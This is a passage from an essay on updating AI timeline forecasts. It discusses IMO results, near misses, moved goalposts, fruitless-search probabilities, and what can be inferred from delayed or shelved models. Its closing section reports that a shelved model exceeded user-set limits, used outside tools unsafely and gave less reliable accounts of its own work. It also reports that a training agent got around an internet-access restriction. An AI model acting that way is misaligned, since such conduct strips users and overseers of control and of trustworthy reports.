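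The critic usually can't check, because people seldom write such expectations down. A forecaster may publish a probability for gold by some date, but hardly anyone publishes how likely they think a mediocre result is both if gold is coming and if it is not. Even Christiano, who was unusually explicit, gave no such pair of figures for a silver medal. Without those figures, someone who shortens a timeline after a disappointment and someone who lengthens it may both be reasoning well, so they should argue about what each expected.

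### Epoch AI's preview of the 2025 IMO

Before the July 2025 contest, Epoch AI published a statement of this kind, describing what various results would mean and how likely it thought some of them were. It considered AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, separately from general-purpose language models.

Epoch AI warned that a medal alone might mean little. The score needed for gold depends only on how well the human contestants do, and the problems that are hard for AI systems differ from those that are hard for people. AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024 by applying the given condition repeatedly in a long, tedious case-by-case proof. Epoch AI doubted that this ability would be much use in most interesting mathematics. It considered a creative solution the most informative result, because such a solution would suggest that AI could handle problems unlike those in its training data.

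| Result | Meaning stated in advance | Chance given | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold | Perhaps nothing, if brute force was enough | 70% | Google's gold came from a language model instead |
| AlphaProof shows creativity | A new ability | 5% | No AlphaProof result to judge |
| A language model solves three problems | Better proof-writing, with limited wider importance | 60% | Two models solved five |
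| A language model solves problem 3 or 6, or finds a creative solution | At least a leap in proof-writing, and much more if creative | 5% | Both models solved problem 3, without notable creativity |

The AlphaProof forecasts applied only if Google released a result for AlphaProof, so the gold that Google won with a language model doesn't count for or against them. The 70 percent forecast has some indirect support, because a model from the company Harmonic that also writes formal proofs solved the five easier problems. Of the forecasts about language models, the 60 percent one came true by a wide margin, and so did one that Epoch AI had given a 5 percent chance.

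Epoch AI's August follow-up, *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), attributes this to an unusual set of problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is very easy by IMO standards and 50 is "brutal". The five problems the models solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the one they failed was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower.

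Problem 3 is normally one of the two hardest, but this time its difficulty rating was only 25. In May, Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released before the contest, also solved problem 3 when outside evaluators gave it four tries and let it choose from 32 of its own attempts on each try. A model with no new abilities would therefore have had a good chance of solving problem 3, so a correct solution had a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that language models had gained new abilities.

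Observers could learn little from the failure on problem 6, for the opposite reason. The problem was so hard that a model with substantial new abilities would probably have failed it too, and Epoch AI concluded that the failure ruled out only extremely rapid progress. The contest had no problem rated around 35 or 40, which would have been a better test.

The details of the solutions support this reading. The obvious approach works on problem 3, and both models used roughly the same approach as people do. The models had more trouble with problem 1, the easiest for humans, which is about lines covering a triangular grid of points. A person can see that removing one side of the triangle leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution covers that step in a sentence, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra.

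Epoch AI had said in its preview that solving problem 3 or 6 would show at least a leap in proof-writing, but after models solved problem 3, it called the progress "incremental". This looks like the kind of reinterpretation that an advance statement should prevent, although here it made a success count for less rather than a failure count for more. In fairness, Epoch AI had also said beforehand that people would need to examine the particular problems, and the difficulty ratings came from Chen. But it had used a problem's position in the contest as a proxy for difficulty, and the proxy failed. It would have had nothing to reinterpret if it had instead promised to be impressed by a solution to any problem that Chen rated 35 or higher.

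Epoch AI did credit the models with reliability. Each model could submit only one answer per problem, and each wrote five proofs without a logical gap, in ordinary language that no program can check. Epoch AI thought this ability could matter well beyond mathematics.

Other readers thought the important news was the method. TheBayesian (2025), in *TheBayesian's Shortform*, barely updated on Google DeepMind's gold, because the problems were easy and DeepMind's 2024 system might also have won gold on them, but was surprised by a gold from a general reasoning model like OpenAI's. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* makes a similar argument about OpenAI's general-purpose methods, and notes that Google's model was also a language model working in ordinary prose. If so, Google's result should have surprised TheBayesian for the same reason OpenAI's did.

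These reactions are compatible with Epoch AI's, since a medal, the difficulty of the problems and the type of system that solved them are separate pieces of evidence. Epoch AI had published no probability for a language model solving five of the six problems, but any model that did so would have to solve problem 3 or problem 6. Its forecast therefore implied at most a 5 percent chance of the gold-level scores. That made them a considerable surprise, although Epoch AI later judged that they showed little new ability.

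## How falling short comes to count as progress

Anna shortened her timeline after a mediocre test because she had expected less. An observer who had expected more can end up in the same place in four steps:

1. Someone names a goal, such as IMO gold.
2. An attempt misses the goal but beats the best earlier result.
3. The observer compares the score with the earlier result instead of the goal, so that a shortfall becomes a gain.
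4. The observer extends the gain into a trend and works out when the trend will reach the goal.

Any score between the previous best and the goal is an improvement on the first and falls short of the second, so an observer who chooses the comparison after seeing the score also chooses the direction of the update. Always comparing new results with the previous best is also a mistake. Because the previous best never goes down, the observer will see either a gain or no change. Unless she treats "no change" as bad news, she can only ever raise her forecast, which violates conservation of expected evidence.

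As with Anna and Ben, the right comparison is with the score the observer expected. The company's goal isn't the right standard either, because a company can aim for gold while everybody expects it to fall short.

### AlphaProof's silver medal

Two DeepMind systems attempted the July 2024 IMO problems. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean and improves by training on the proofs Lean accepts, while AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the systems earned full marks on four of the six problems, scoring 28 out of 42 points. A gold medal required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 human contestants reached.

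How far the systems fell short depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The gold threshold | 28 points against 29 | One point short |
| Gold without partial credit | Four problems against five | One whole problem short |
| The contest's time limit | Up to three days on a problem, against 4.5 hours for three | At least 16 times too slow at worst |
| The earlier AlphaGeometry, on 25 years of IMO geometry | 83% solved against 53% | A clear gain |

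Of the three shortfalls, the one-point gap makes the result look best. A student with 28 points might have reached gold with a little partial credit on a fifth problem. But the terms Paul Christiano later set out for his bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky allow no partial credit, so the next possible score after 28 is 35. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, and the systems had solved no problems in that area.

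The creator of Manifold's market *Will an AI get bronze or silver on any International Math Olympiad* thought at first that the result did not count as a silver, because the systems had exceeded the time limit by a factor of about 15. He was less troubled that people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. One trader objected that the Lean version of problem 6 contained the answer, as the formal problems used in 2022 often did. The objection seems mistaken, since Google DeepMind reported that AlphaProof had found the answers itself before proving them.

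Some readers compared Google DeepMind's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) result with both the contest's standards and earlier AI systems. Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, announced the result on the Lean community's chat site. Three minutes later, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether anyone could claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem. Five minutes after that, he congratulated the team because the result "hammers SOTA", meaning it was far better than the previous state of the art. Both remarks were fair, but a reader who saw only the second would have missed the shortfall.

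The next day Romero (2024), who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, called the medal "almost gold" and the news the most important and most surprising in AI that year. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who helped to score the solutions, was impressed by a construction that was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Gowers had good reason to update, because the result exceeded what he had believed possible. "Almost gold" gives only the distance from the goal, so readers can't tell from it whether 28 points was more or less than Romero had expected.

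### How the betting market moved

Traders on the Manifold market for Christiano's bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, moved sharply towards gold. The chart has a label of +20% beside an article claiming that DeepMind's systems had reached silver level, which the label describes as "Retracted, possibly wrong, possibly embargo-breaking". A second label, beside DeepMind's later announcement, shows +30%. The labels don't show the prices before and after, or how much of the first rise remained after the retraction.

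The article turned out to be right about the silver. The traders had reacted to an unreliable report and then again when DeepMind confirmed it, which is reasonable if they had doubted it in between.

It is harder to say whether the second rise was too large. That autumn, traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* were placing orders at around 70 percent. If the announcement raised the price from about 40 to about 70 percent, the odds rose from 2:3 to 7:3, a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Traders would then have judged a silver in 2024 to be 3.5 times as likely if gold was coming by the deadline as if it was not. That is plausible, because a system on course for gold in 2025 would probably be doing well a year earlier. The price also later fell, from about 91 percent in February 2025 to 45 percent shortly before the July contest, so these traders did not only revise their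 forecasts upwards.

Christiano had said in February 2022 that a bronze or silver would not change his forecasts. Those forecasts were about transformative AI by 2040 and a hard takeoff, while the traders were betting on gold by the end of 2025, so he was not necessarily disagreeing with them. He did see a connection between silver and gold. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he imagined a team winning bronze one year, then getting a silver or gold the next "based on how lucky they get", and trying again if it was only a silver.

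This connection means that a silver could not leave his 2040 forecast entirely unchanged if another contest was still to come. He had put transformative AI by 2040 at 25 percent, or about 40 percent if an AI won gold. If he had agreed with the traders after the silver and put gold at 70 percent, his figures would have implied

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 25% = 35.5%

Most of the 15-point rise he had reserved for a gold would therefore have been due a year early.

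But Christiano had reasons to infer less from the silver than the traders did. Shortly before the 2025 contest, he wrote on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the systems had solved roughly the kinds of problem he had expected, and that solving those kinds was enough for gold in 10 to 20 percent of years. If those were the chances of gold in 2025, his 2040 forecast after the silver should have been between 26.5 and 28 percent. Someone who used his numbers and expected little further improvement could almost have ignored the silver, as he had said he would.

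### Near misses outside AI

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar habit among political experts, who often defended their failed forecasts as "almost right". A forecaster who had expected gold in 2024 could say the same because the score was 28, one point short of gold. To be consistent, that forecaster would also have to concede that the forecast was almost wrong if the score had been 29. People who make allowances only for their misses will think their forecasts are better than they are.

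Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied near misses, in which a project escapes disaster by luck, and found that managers judged them much as they judged successes. The managers focused on the outcome and gave too little weight to how easily it could have been different. AlphaProof narrowly missed a success rather than a disaster, but luck may have affected its result too, and observers disagreed about whether it helped or hurt. A trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* thought AlphaProof had "arguably got lucky" with problem 6, while Epoch AI thought it had been "a bit unlucky" that year. An observer who takes the medal as a plain measure of ability unknowingly assumes that luck made no difference.

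These findings come from research on politics and management. They make it plausible that people misread near misses in AI, but they can't show that anyone who raised a forecast in July 2024 did so for a bad reason.

### Whether the first step leads to the goal

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, warned against the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that an early success lies on a path that leads to the goal. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credited the term to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. A method can produce a real early success and still stop working long before the goal. Dreyfus's objection applies to the fourth step of the mechanism, where the observer treats a gain as a trend.

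One objection is that partial scores did come before success in olympiad mathematics. OpenAI's 2022 prover solved formal versions of two old IMO problems, DeepMind's systems scored 28 points (silver) in 2024, and two language models scored 35 (gold) in 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) mentioned the earlier silver when it announced its gold. Someone who had extrapolated from the first two results would have expected gold at about the right time, while someone who had dismissed both as false starts would have been wrong about the date.

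The line connects different kinds of system, though. AlphaProof worked in Lean, while the models that won gold wrote ordinary prose. Romero had argued in 2024 that AlphaProof must have some "secret sauce" because that year's chatbots failed at simple riddles. A year later, language models, the kind of system he had contrasted with AlphaProof, won gold. Dreyfus's objection still partly counts against the claim that AlphaProof's method led to gold, even though it was wrong as a forecast that gold was far off.

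Traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about this before the contest. One pointed out that leading language models had scored under 5 percent on the American olympiad, which helps select the US team for the IMO. He thought this should be a big update for the more excited traders. Another replied that the market was not limited to language models. A third claimed that language models had already scored 28 points at the IMO, which led to a long argument over whether AlphaProof counted as a language model.

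The answer determined whether the 28 points or the score of under 5 percent was the relevant starting point. Neither turned out to be a good guide, because the 28 points came from a system that did not produce the gold and the low score came from models that newer ones soon overtook. Google DeepMind had mentioned in its 2024 announcement that it was also testing a system that worked in ordinary language, but it reported no score, only that the results "showed great promise".

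The two IMO scores don't measure the same thing either. Epoch AI noted that AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 on Evan Chen's difficulty scale, while none of the problems solved in 2025 was rated above 25. It concluded that the contest had not shown language models catching up with AlphaProof. The rise from 28 to 35 points could reflect easier problems as well as better systems.

An observer can also see a trend that isn't there by counting the same result twice. In February 2025 a trader posted on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that AlphaGeometry 2 had solved 42 of the 50 IMO geometry problems set since 2000. The same system had been used in the silver-medal attempt, and DeepMind had published nearly the same success rate at that time. Someone then argued in a comment that AI had already been "barely close to gold last time", so the improvement they saw in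 this result, together with the new reasoning models, should be enough. Someone acknowledged in a later comment that the system was the same.

### When a partial score predicts the goal

Suppose a system solves four problems out of six and needs five for gold. If it has a two-thirds chance of solving each problem, whatever the subject, it has a 35 percent chance of solving at least five next year without any improvement. A modest improvement that raised its chance on each problem to five sixths would raise its chance of gold to 74 percent. In this case the partial score is a good sign, and extending the trend makes sense.

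Now suppose the system always solves algebra, number theory and geometry problems, and never solves combinatorics problems. It gets the same score, but it has no room to improve in the first three subjects. It will win gold only if the contest happens to have few combinatorics problems or a low threshold. Christiano's 10 to 20 percent applies to a system of this kind.

The 2024 result looked more like the second case. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics. If the two failures had fallen at random among the six problems, the chance of that would have been 1 in 15. Two problems are too few to prove that AlphaProof could never solve combinatorics, but the pattern was a reason to put less weight on the total.

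The type of obstacle matters too. Developers can often speed up a slow system with more or faster chips, so one that needs three days may be closer to gold than one that cannot find the proof at all. One trader on Manifold thought 94 percent was reasonable for the bronze-or-silver market because DeepMind had a year to improve the system and rent more computing power. On the gold market, someone asked how an AI could still fail to win. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records three suggestions, none of which would be visible in a score of 28: an awkward set of problems, the difficulty of fitting the computation into 4.5 hours, and a decision by DeepMind that another attempt would cost too much.

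A partial success is also weak evidence if people already expected it. In April 2024 a commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* wrote that Yudkowsky "seems on track to win", because a program had solved 27 of 30 IMO geometry problems, slightly more than an average gold medallist. Two years earlier, a former olympiad jury member had written in the same thread that a program that could solve most IMO geometry problems was very probably already possible. A reader who believed him should have changed their forecast very little when one appeared. The 28 points were more informative because they included points for a number theory problem and for the problem that only five contestants had solved.

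A partial score predicts the goal best when the unsolved part resembles the solved part, when developers know how to close the remaining gap, and when the next test will be much like the last. The prediction also depends on someone making another attempt. These conditions may hold for IMO gold but not for the larger goals that people want to forecast. Even if olympiad scores improve all the way to gold, the claim that gold leads to transformative AI needs separate evidence.

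### Sceptics who raise the standard

Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse by moving the goalposts. A sceptic names a goal, an AI reaches it, and the sceptic then compares the result with a harder goal. The success now looks like a failure, so the sceptic's timeline doesn't change. A sceptic who always does this never finds a reason to shorten their timeline, just as an observer who always compares results with the previous best never finds a reason to lengthen theirs.

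The accusation is so familiar that traders joke about it. After the 2024 silver, one trader asked on Manifold how anyone could call language models "really" intelligent when they needed three days to get a silver medal. When other traders started arguing with him, he had to add that he was being sarcastic.

Real cases of moved goalposts are harder to establish than the joke suggests. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's AI reaches milestone in International Mathematical Olympiad* reported the silver-medal result, then suggested that the true test of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) might be whether a system adds to mathematical knowledge. In 2025 Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* said in its headline that mathematicians weren't impressed by the gold-medal results. Both set a standard above the one the AI had just met, but neither is evidence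 of a moved goalpost unless the same people had earlier said that an olympiad medal would be enough.

In 2022 the former jury member argued that a specialised program might have scored 35 points on the 2015 problems without coming close to the ability needed for that year's hardest one. Anyone who agreed with him then could be unimpressed by a gold in 2025 without changing their standard. Epoch AI's change of mind about problem 3 is more open to question. Its reason was good, but a believer could give an equally good reason for discounting a failure on an unusually hard problem, and anyone who accepts one kind of reason should be willing to accept the other.

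People can also loosen a milestone's criteria so that an AI meets them. In early 2025 a trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* wanted to test OpenAI's newest models on the 2024 problems. He thought the bet would be settled "at least in spirit" if one of them earned gold within the time limit and OpenAI confirmed that it had never seen the problems. Others objected that the AI had to exist before the contest it was tested on. Christiano agreed and said that, by that point, he would judge only by the 2025 IMO. He later said he would have given a much higher probability to an AI winning gold on any past IMO at any time, so accepting such a result would have meant scoring his 8 percent forecast against an easier event.

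## What delays, silence and shelved models show

Unlike a score of 28 points, a result that never appears gives observers nothing to argue over. Veedrac told LGS that a reasonable person should still lengthen a timeline in response to non-releases. How much to lengthen it depends on when the observer expected the result and why it might be missing.

### Seven empty drawers

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine looking for a letter. An assistant remembers to put letters in an eight-drawer desk 80 percent of the time, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any drawer. The searcher opens the drawers one at a time and finds nothing. The students had to judge, after each empty drawer, how likely it was that the letter was in the desk at all and how likely it was that the next drawer held it.

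The answer is easier to see if the desk has ten drawers, two of them locked. The letter is certainly in one of the ten, so each has a 10 percent chance and the eight unlocked drawers have 80 percent between them. An empty drawer drops out, and the letter is equally likely to be in any drawer that remains, locked or not. After i empty drawers, the chances are

letter in an unlocked drawer = (8 − i) ÷ (10 − i)

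letter in the next drawer = 1 ÷ (10 − i)

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer makes the letter less likely to be in the desk at all, but more likely to be in the next drawer. Likewise, if a forecaster spreads a 50 percent chance evenly over ten years, nine uneventful years lower the chance for the whole period to 9 percent but raise the chance for the coming year from 5 percent to 9. She can then say that the event has never been more likely to happen next year without ignoring nine years of failure, as a critic might think she has. She would be ignoring them only if she still put the chance for the whole period at 50 percent.

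Someone who starts out certain of success, by contrast, grows more hopeful after each failure. Falk and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. He stays certain after each empty bust, so he becomes more confident that the pearl is in the next one, and he finds it in the last. A forecaster who is certain that AI will reach a milestone by 2030 will likewise take every quiet year as a reason to expect it the year after. This resembles LGS's charge that people read failures as progress, and the fault lies in the forecaster's initial certainty.

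The rising chance for the next drawer also depends on the searcher never opening the same drawer twice. Falk and colleagues imagine an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has tried and picks one at random each time. After seven failures, the chance that the letter is in her desk is 61 percent, and the chance that she finds it on the next try has fallen from 10 percent to under 8. A quiet year should therefore raise the forecast for the next one if researchers ruled out one of a short list of approaches, and lower it if they repeated an attempt that has the same unknown chance of success every time.

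### How people answered

Falk and colleagues gave 61 American students the desk problem and a matching one about a late-night bus that may have stopped running. Each student answered two forms, one about the whole search or wait and one about the next step. No one got all three numbers right on any form. Thirty-five students saw that the overall chance falls and 27 saw that the chance for the next step rises, but only 12 saw both.

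In two thirds of the answers, students held one of the numbers fixed. On 43 of the 122 forms, they kept the overall chance at its initial 80 percent. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" LGS accused people of the same mistake over self-driving cars. On another 38 forms, students kept the chance for each remaining drawer at 10 percent. This makes the chance for the whole desk fall too quickly, to 70, 40 and 10 percent after one, four and seven empty drawers, when the right answers are 78, 67 and 33.

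So not everyone who misjudges an unsuccessful search is too hopeful, and people can misjudge one without having any stake in the result. Some of the students compared the search to a lottery or to coin tosses, where earlier results don't matter. Falk and colleagues suspect that introductory statistics courses had taught these students to distrust all learning from a run of failures.

The picture with two locked drawers helped students with the desk problem. In one group of 54, 18 solved it using the picture, and in a second group of 109, 44 percent got the overall chances right and 67 percent got the chances for the next drawer right. None of the 163 students then solved the bus problem, which has the same solution. Someone waiting for an AI milestone is more like the person at the bus stop, because she has no drawers to cross off.

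### Each year since 1956

Nobody knows how long artificial general intelligence (AGI) should take, whereas the traveller at the bus stop knows that the bus will come within half an hour if it is running. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) modelled this situation by imagining someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI had not arrived. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

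In the simplest version, each year is one attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Each failure is evidence that the task is harder than it seemed, so the estimated chance for the next year falls, as it does for the absent-minded professor. Under a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success after N failures is 1 ÷ (N + 2). After 64 years of failure, the chance is 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20 percent for the whole period up to 2036. But the rule gives the first year a 50 percent chance, which Davidson considers far too high.

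He therefore lets the user choose the chance for the first year, and his own central value is 1 in 300. With the setting he prefers for how quickly to learn from failure, the chance after N failures is

1 ÷ (300 + N)

In Davidson's model, 64 years of failure lower the chance of AGI arriving in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. The chance of it arriving was about 5 percent for the first 16 years of the field and is about 4 percent for the 16 years up to the end of 2036. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it soon. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5 percent must have thought from the beginning that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

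If each 1 percent increase in the computing power used for AI counts as an attempt, instead of each year, the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4 to 15 percent, because recent growth in computing power means many attempts per year. Counting this way also makes a year without AGI during a boom stronger negative evidence than a year without it in the 1970s. Davidson's overall estimate, which combines several versions, was about 8 percent, and he found anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible.

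A LessWrong commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the model, called the model useless because there is no clear "first trial" that anyone could sensibly assign a probability. Davidson argues that research need not be a literal series of separate attempts, since the model is in effect a probability distribution over the total effort required. This answers the objection about trials, but not the one about assigning a sensible probability. He chose the first-year probability by rough comparison with other ambitious technologies, and it affects the result more than any other input.

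The model is also meant as a starting point, before the forecaster considers what AI systems can do. It supports making only a small revision to a long-range forecast after one more year without AGI. This reasoning doesn't apply to people who had expected driverless trucks by 2018, or a particular model in June, because they had put much of their probability on a short period that then passed.

### Silence from people who know the result

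A company that has tested a model usually knows how it performed and can decide whether to publish the results. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out what others should infer from silence in such cases.

Suppose a company's model gets a score from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The company can publish the score or say nothing, but cannot lie, and it wants readers to rate the model as highly as possible. Readers who hear nothing might first guess 3, the average. A company with a 4 or a 5 would then gain by publishing. Readers can work this out, so they conclude that a silent company has a 1, 2 or 3 and lower their guess to 2. Now a company with a 3 gains by publishing, so readers lower their guess to 1.5. A company with a 2 then gains by publishing too. In the end only companies with the lowest score stay silent, and readers should take silence to mean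 a 1.

The argument breaks down if the company may have nothing to publish, a possibility that the accounting scholar Ronald Dye added in 1985. Silence is then worse news the more confident readers are that the company ran the test. If they think there is a 50 percent chance that it did, a company with a 1 or a 2 can hide among those with no score, and readers should guess about 2.6, only a little below the average. If they are 90 percent sure, they should guess about 1.7.

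Jin, Luca and Martin tested the theory with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Senders decided whether to disclose private information, and receivers acted on what they had or had not heard. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders who expected more trust from receivers withheld more, and senders' expectations were accurate on average.

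The receivers acted in line with their stated beliefs, so their mistake was in what they believed silence meant. Jin and colleagues found this excessive trust where receivers had no repeated feedback. Observers of AI mostly lack such feedback too, since they rarely find out what a silent company had. However, the experiment used a simple game with invented stakes, and people who follow AI companies for a living may be more suspicious than its receivers.

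People may also fail to notice silence. Psychologists have found that animals and people learn more easily from the presence of something than from its absence, which they call the feature-positive effect. Herbert Jenkins and Robert Sainsbury described it in pigeons around 1970. The birds easily learned that a distinctive mark meant food, but had great difficulty learning that the mark meant no food.

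The effect could in principle favour either side in the argument over AI, because a predicted slowdown that never came is also an absence. But progress usually reaches the public as an announcement, while a lack of progress often produces no news, so people who learn mainly from what they see will tend to learn more from the progress.

### AlphaProof after the silver medal

Google announced AlphaProof's silver-medal result in July 2024. A year later, Epoch AI noted that Google had said little about the system since. This was surprising because Google could have entered it in other well-known contests, such as the American olympiad or the Putnam, the leading American contest for college students. Epoch AI suggested that Google might have moved its effort elsewhere, or found further progress too expensive or impossible. In its notes, Epoch AI added that Google might publish only an impressive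 result, or might have used AlphaProof's output to train a language model.

| Possible reason for the silence | What it would imply about capability |
|---|---|
| Google moved its effort elsewhere | Little about how far AlphaProof could have gone |
| Progress had become too expensive | The method still works, and cheaper computing could revive it |
| Progress had become impossible | The method has reached its limit |
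| Google had results but found them unimpressive | AlphaProof has improved less than people hoped |
| Google used AlphaProof to train a language model | Progress continues in a system with another name |

Epoch AI admitted it was unsure how to allow for Google publishing only good news, and thought its 70 percent forecast of an AlphaProof gold was probably too low for that reason. To illustrate how much this might matter, suppose 70 percent is the chance that the system is good enough for gold, and there is an even chance that Google tests it at the contest, whether or not it is good enough. Suppose also that Google would always publish a gold but only half of its failures. Then a published result has an 82 percent chance of being a gold. If Google publishes nothing, the chance that AlphaProof was good enough falls from 70 to 61 percent.

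Silence is only mildly bad news in this example, because Google most likely ran no test. If observers had been sure that Google entered AlphaProof, silence could only have meant a failure.

In July 2025 Google won its gold with a language model and released no AlphaProof score from the contest. Anyone who had concluded from the year of silence that Google was making no progress in mathematics would have been wrong, though AlphaProof itself may have stalled. The two claims need separate forecasts, because a missing result from one system is much stronger evidence that the system has stalled than that the company has.

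### Claude 3.5 Opus and hidden progress

When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, would follow later that year, but it never released a model with that name. In November, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had trained the model and found that it improved less than it should have, given its size and cost. In December, the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that the model had turned out well and that Anthropic had kept it to produce training data for a better Sonnet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that no larger model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet.

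Each account implies something different about capability. A disappointing model would suggest that making models larger was bringing smaller gains. A good model that cost too much to offer to customers would suggest that the gains continued but would reach the public later. A good model that Anthropic used to train others would mean that progress was further ahead than outsiders could see. Amodei's statement is evidence against this last account, at least for Sonnet, although outsiders could not check it.

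Readers can justifiably treat the absence of Claude 3.5 Opus as a sign of hidden progress only if they think Anthropic was more likely to withhold a very good model than a mediocre one. That could be true if companies keep their best systems for internal use. But by conservation of expected evidence, those readers should then find an ordinary release of the model slightly disappointing. Anyone who would have counted both the release and the non-release as progress made the mistake that LGS described.

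### Gemini 3.5 Pro

An innocent explanation was less plausible for Google's delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026, because observers knew that the model existed. Google had previewed it at its developer conference in May and promised it for June. According to Business Today's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations*, which cites Bloomberg, the model was weak at writing code. Google added more programming examples to the training data in late June, but the model improved less than the company had hoped, and Google was restarting the training. Google said only that it was testing the model with partners.

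In August the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed a SemiAnalysis report that Google might have shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro and might promote its Gemini 4 series early to fill the gap (*消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型*, 2026). The model had appeared for about half an hour in July on Arena, a public site for comparing AI systems, and one user had time for a single drawing test. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google.

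If the accounts of weak coding are right, the delay is negative evidence about Google's progress. Google might instead have judged that the model cost too much to run, which would delay wide use more than the underlying ability, or skipped a finished model because a better one was close, which would be good news. The restarted training makes it less likely that either fully explains the delay, though the press accounts rely on unnamed sources and Google did not confirm them.

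The delay matters less to a forecast of when the first company will reach a milestone. Suppose Google and two other companies each have an independent 30 percent chance of reaching it this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 66 percent. If Google drops out and the other two are unaffected, the chance falls to 51 percent. If Google's trouble also reveals an obstacle that halves the other two companies' chances, it falls to 28 percent.

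By the time of the delay, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Business Today. This suggests that the difficulty was mostly specific to Google. An observer could reasonably have become more pessimistic about Google without changing their forecast for AI as a whole.

People noticed this non-release. Business Today links it to a fall of about 4 percent in the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, on 16 July. The month promised for the release had ended two weeks earlier, so investors may have reacted more to press accounts of the reasons than to the missed date. Share prices also reflect Alphabet's expected profits, so a fall does not show that anyone changed their forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

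### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, and explained why. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It also gave less reliable accounts of its own work.

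OpenAI reduced what it calls "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described a trade-off, in that a model that gets past more obstacles is also more likely to get past one that its user meant to keep in place.

On this account, the non-release gives no reason to push back forecasts of what AI can do. It might even be a reason to bring them forward slightly, since observers learned that OpenAI had a more persistent model than the one on sale. Yet Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* recounts that the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, called the decision one of the clearest signs so far that misbehaving agents could slow the industry down. The two readings are compatible if the first is about when a model can do a task and the second is about when the public can use it.

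Some milestones require both capability and restraint. An AI that can do an office worker's job without supervision has to stay within the limits of the job, so a model that exceeds its authority has not reached that milestone, however many tasks it completes. If every gain in persistence makes a model harder to keep within those limits, forecasts for such milestones should move later even while test scores rise.

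Observers also had to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a company might prefer to describe a disappointing model as too risky to release. Cost could also be a reason to hold a model back, as could the scrutiny OpenAI was facing that month over several security incidents. A disappointing model would be evidence of weaker progress in capability, but observers could infer little about capability from high costs or outside pressure.

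OpenAI itself claimed that GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable, but it also admitted that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and had done worse on two safety evaluations. A company that only wanted to hide weak performance could have given a less embarrassing reason, so the admission makes OpenAI's explanation more credible, though it doesn't prove it.

The incidents are separate evidence. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and other work with its most capable models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The training pause was a better reason than the shelved release to forecast that new capabilities would arrive later, because pausing training delays later models, while shelving a finished model delays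 only its use.

Both delays proved short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), and had by then resumed training with internet access cut off. OpenAI said the new model was its most capable for complex professional work and beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of such work at a fraction of the cost. The public got a newer Astra less than seven weeks after the old one had been due, so anyone who added a year to a timeline in September overreacted.

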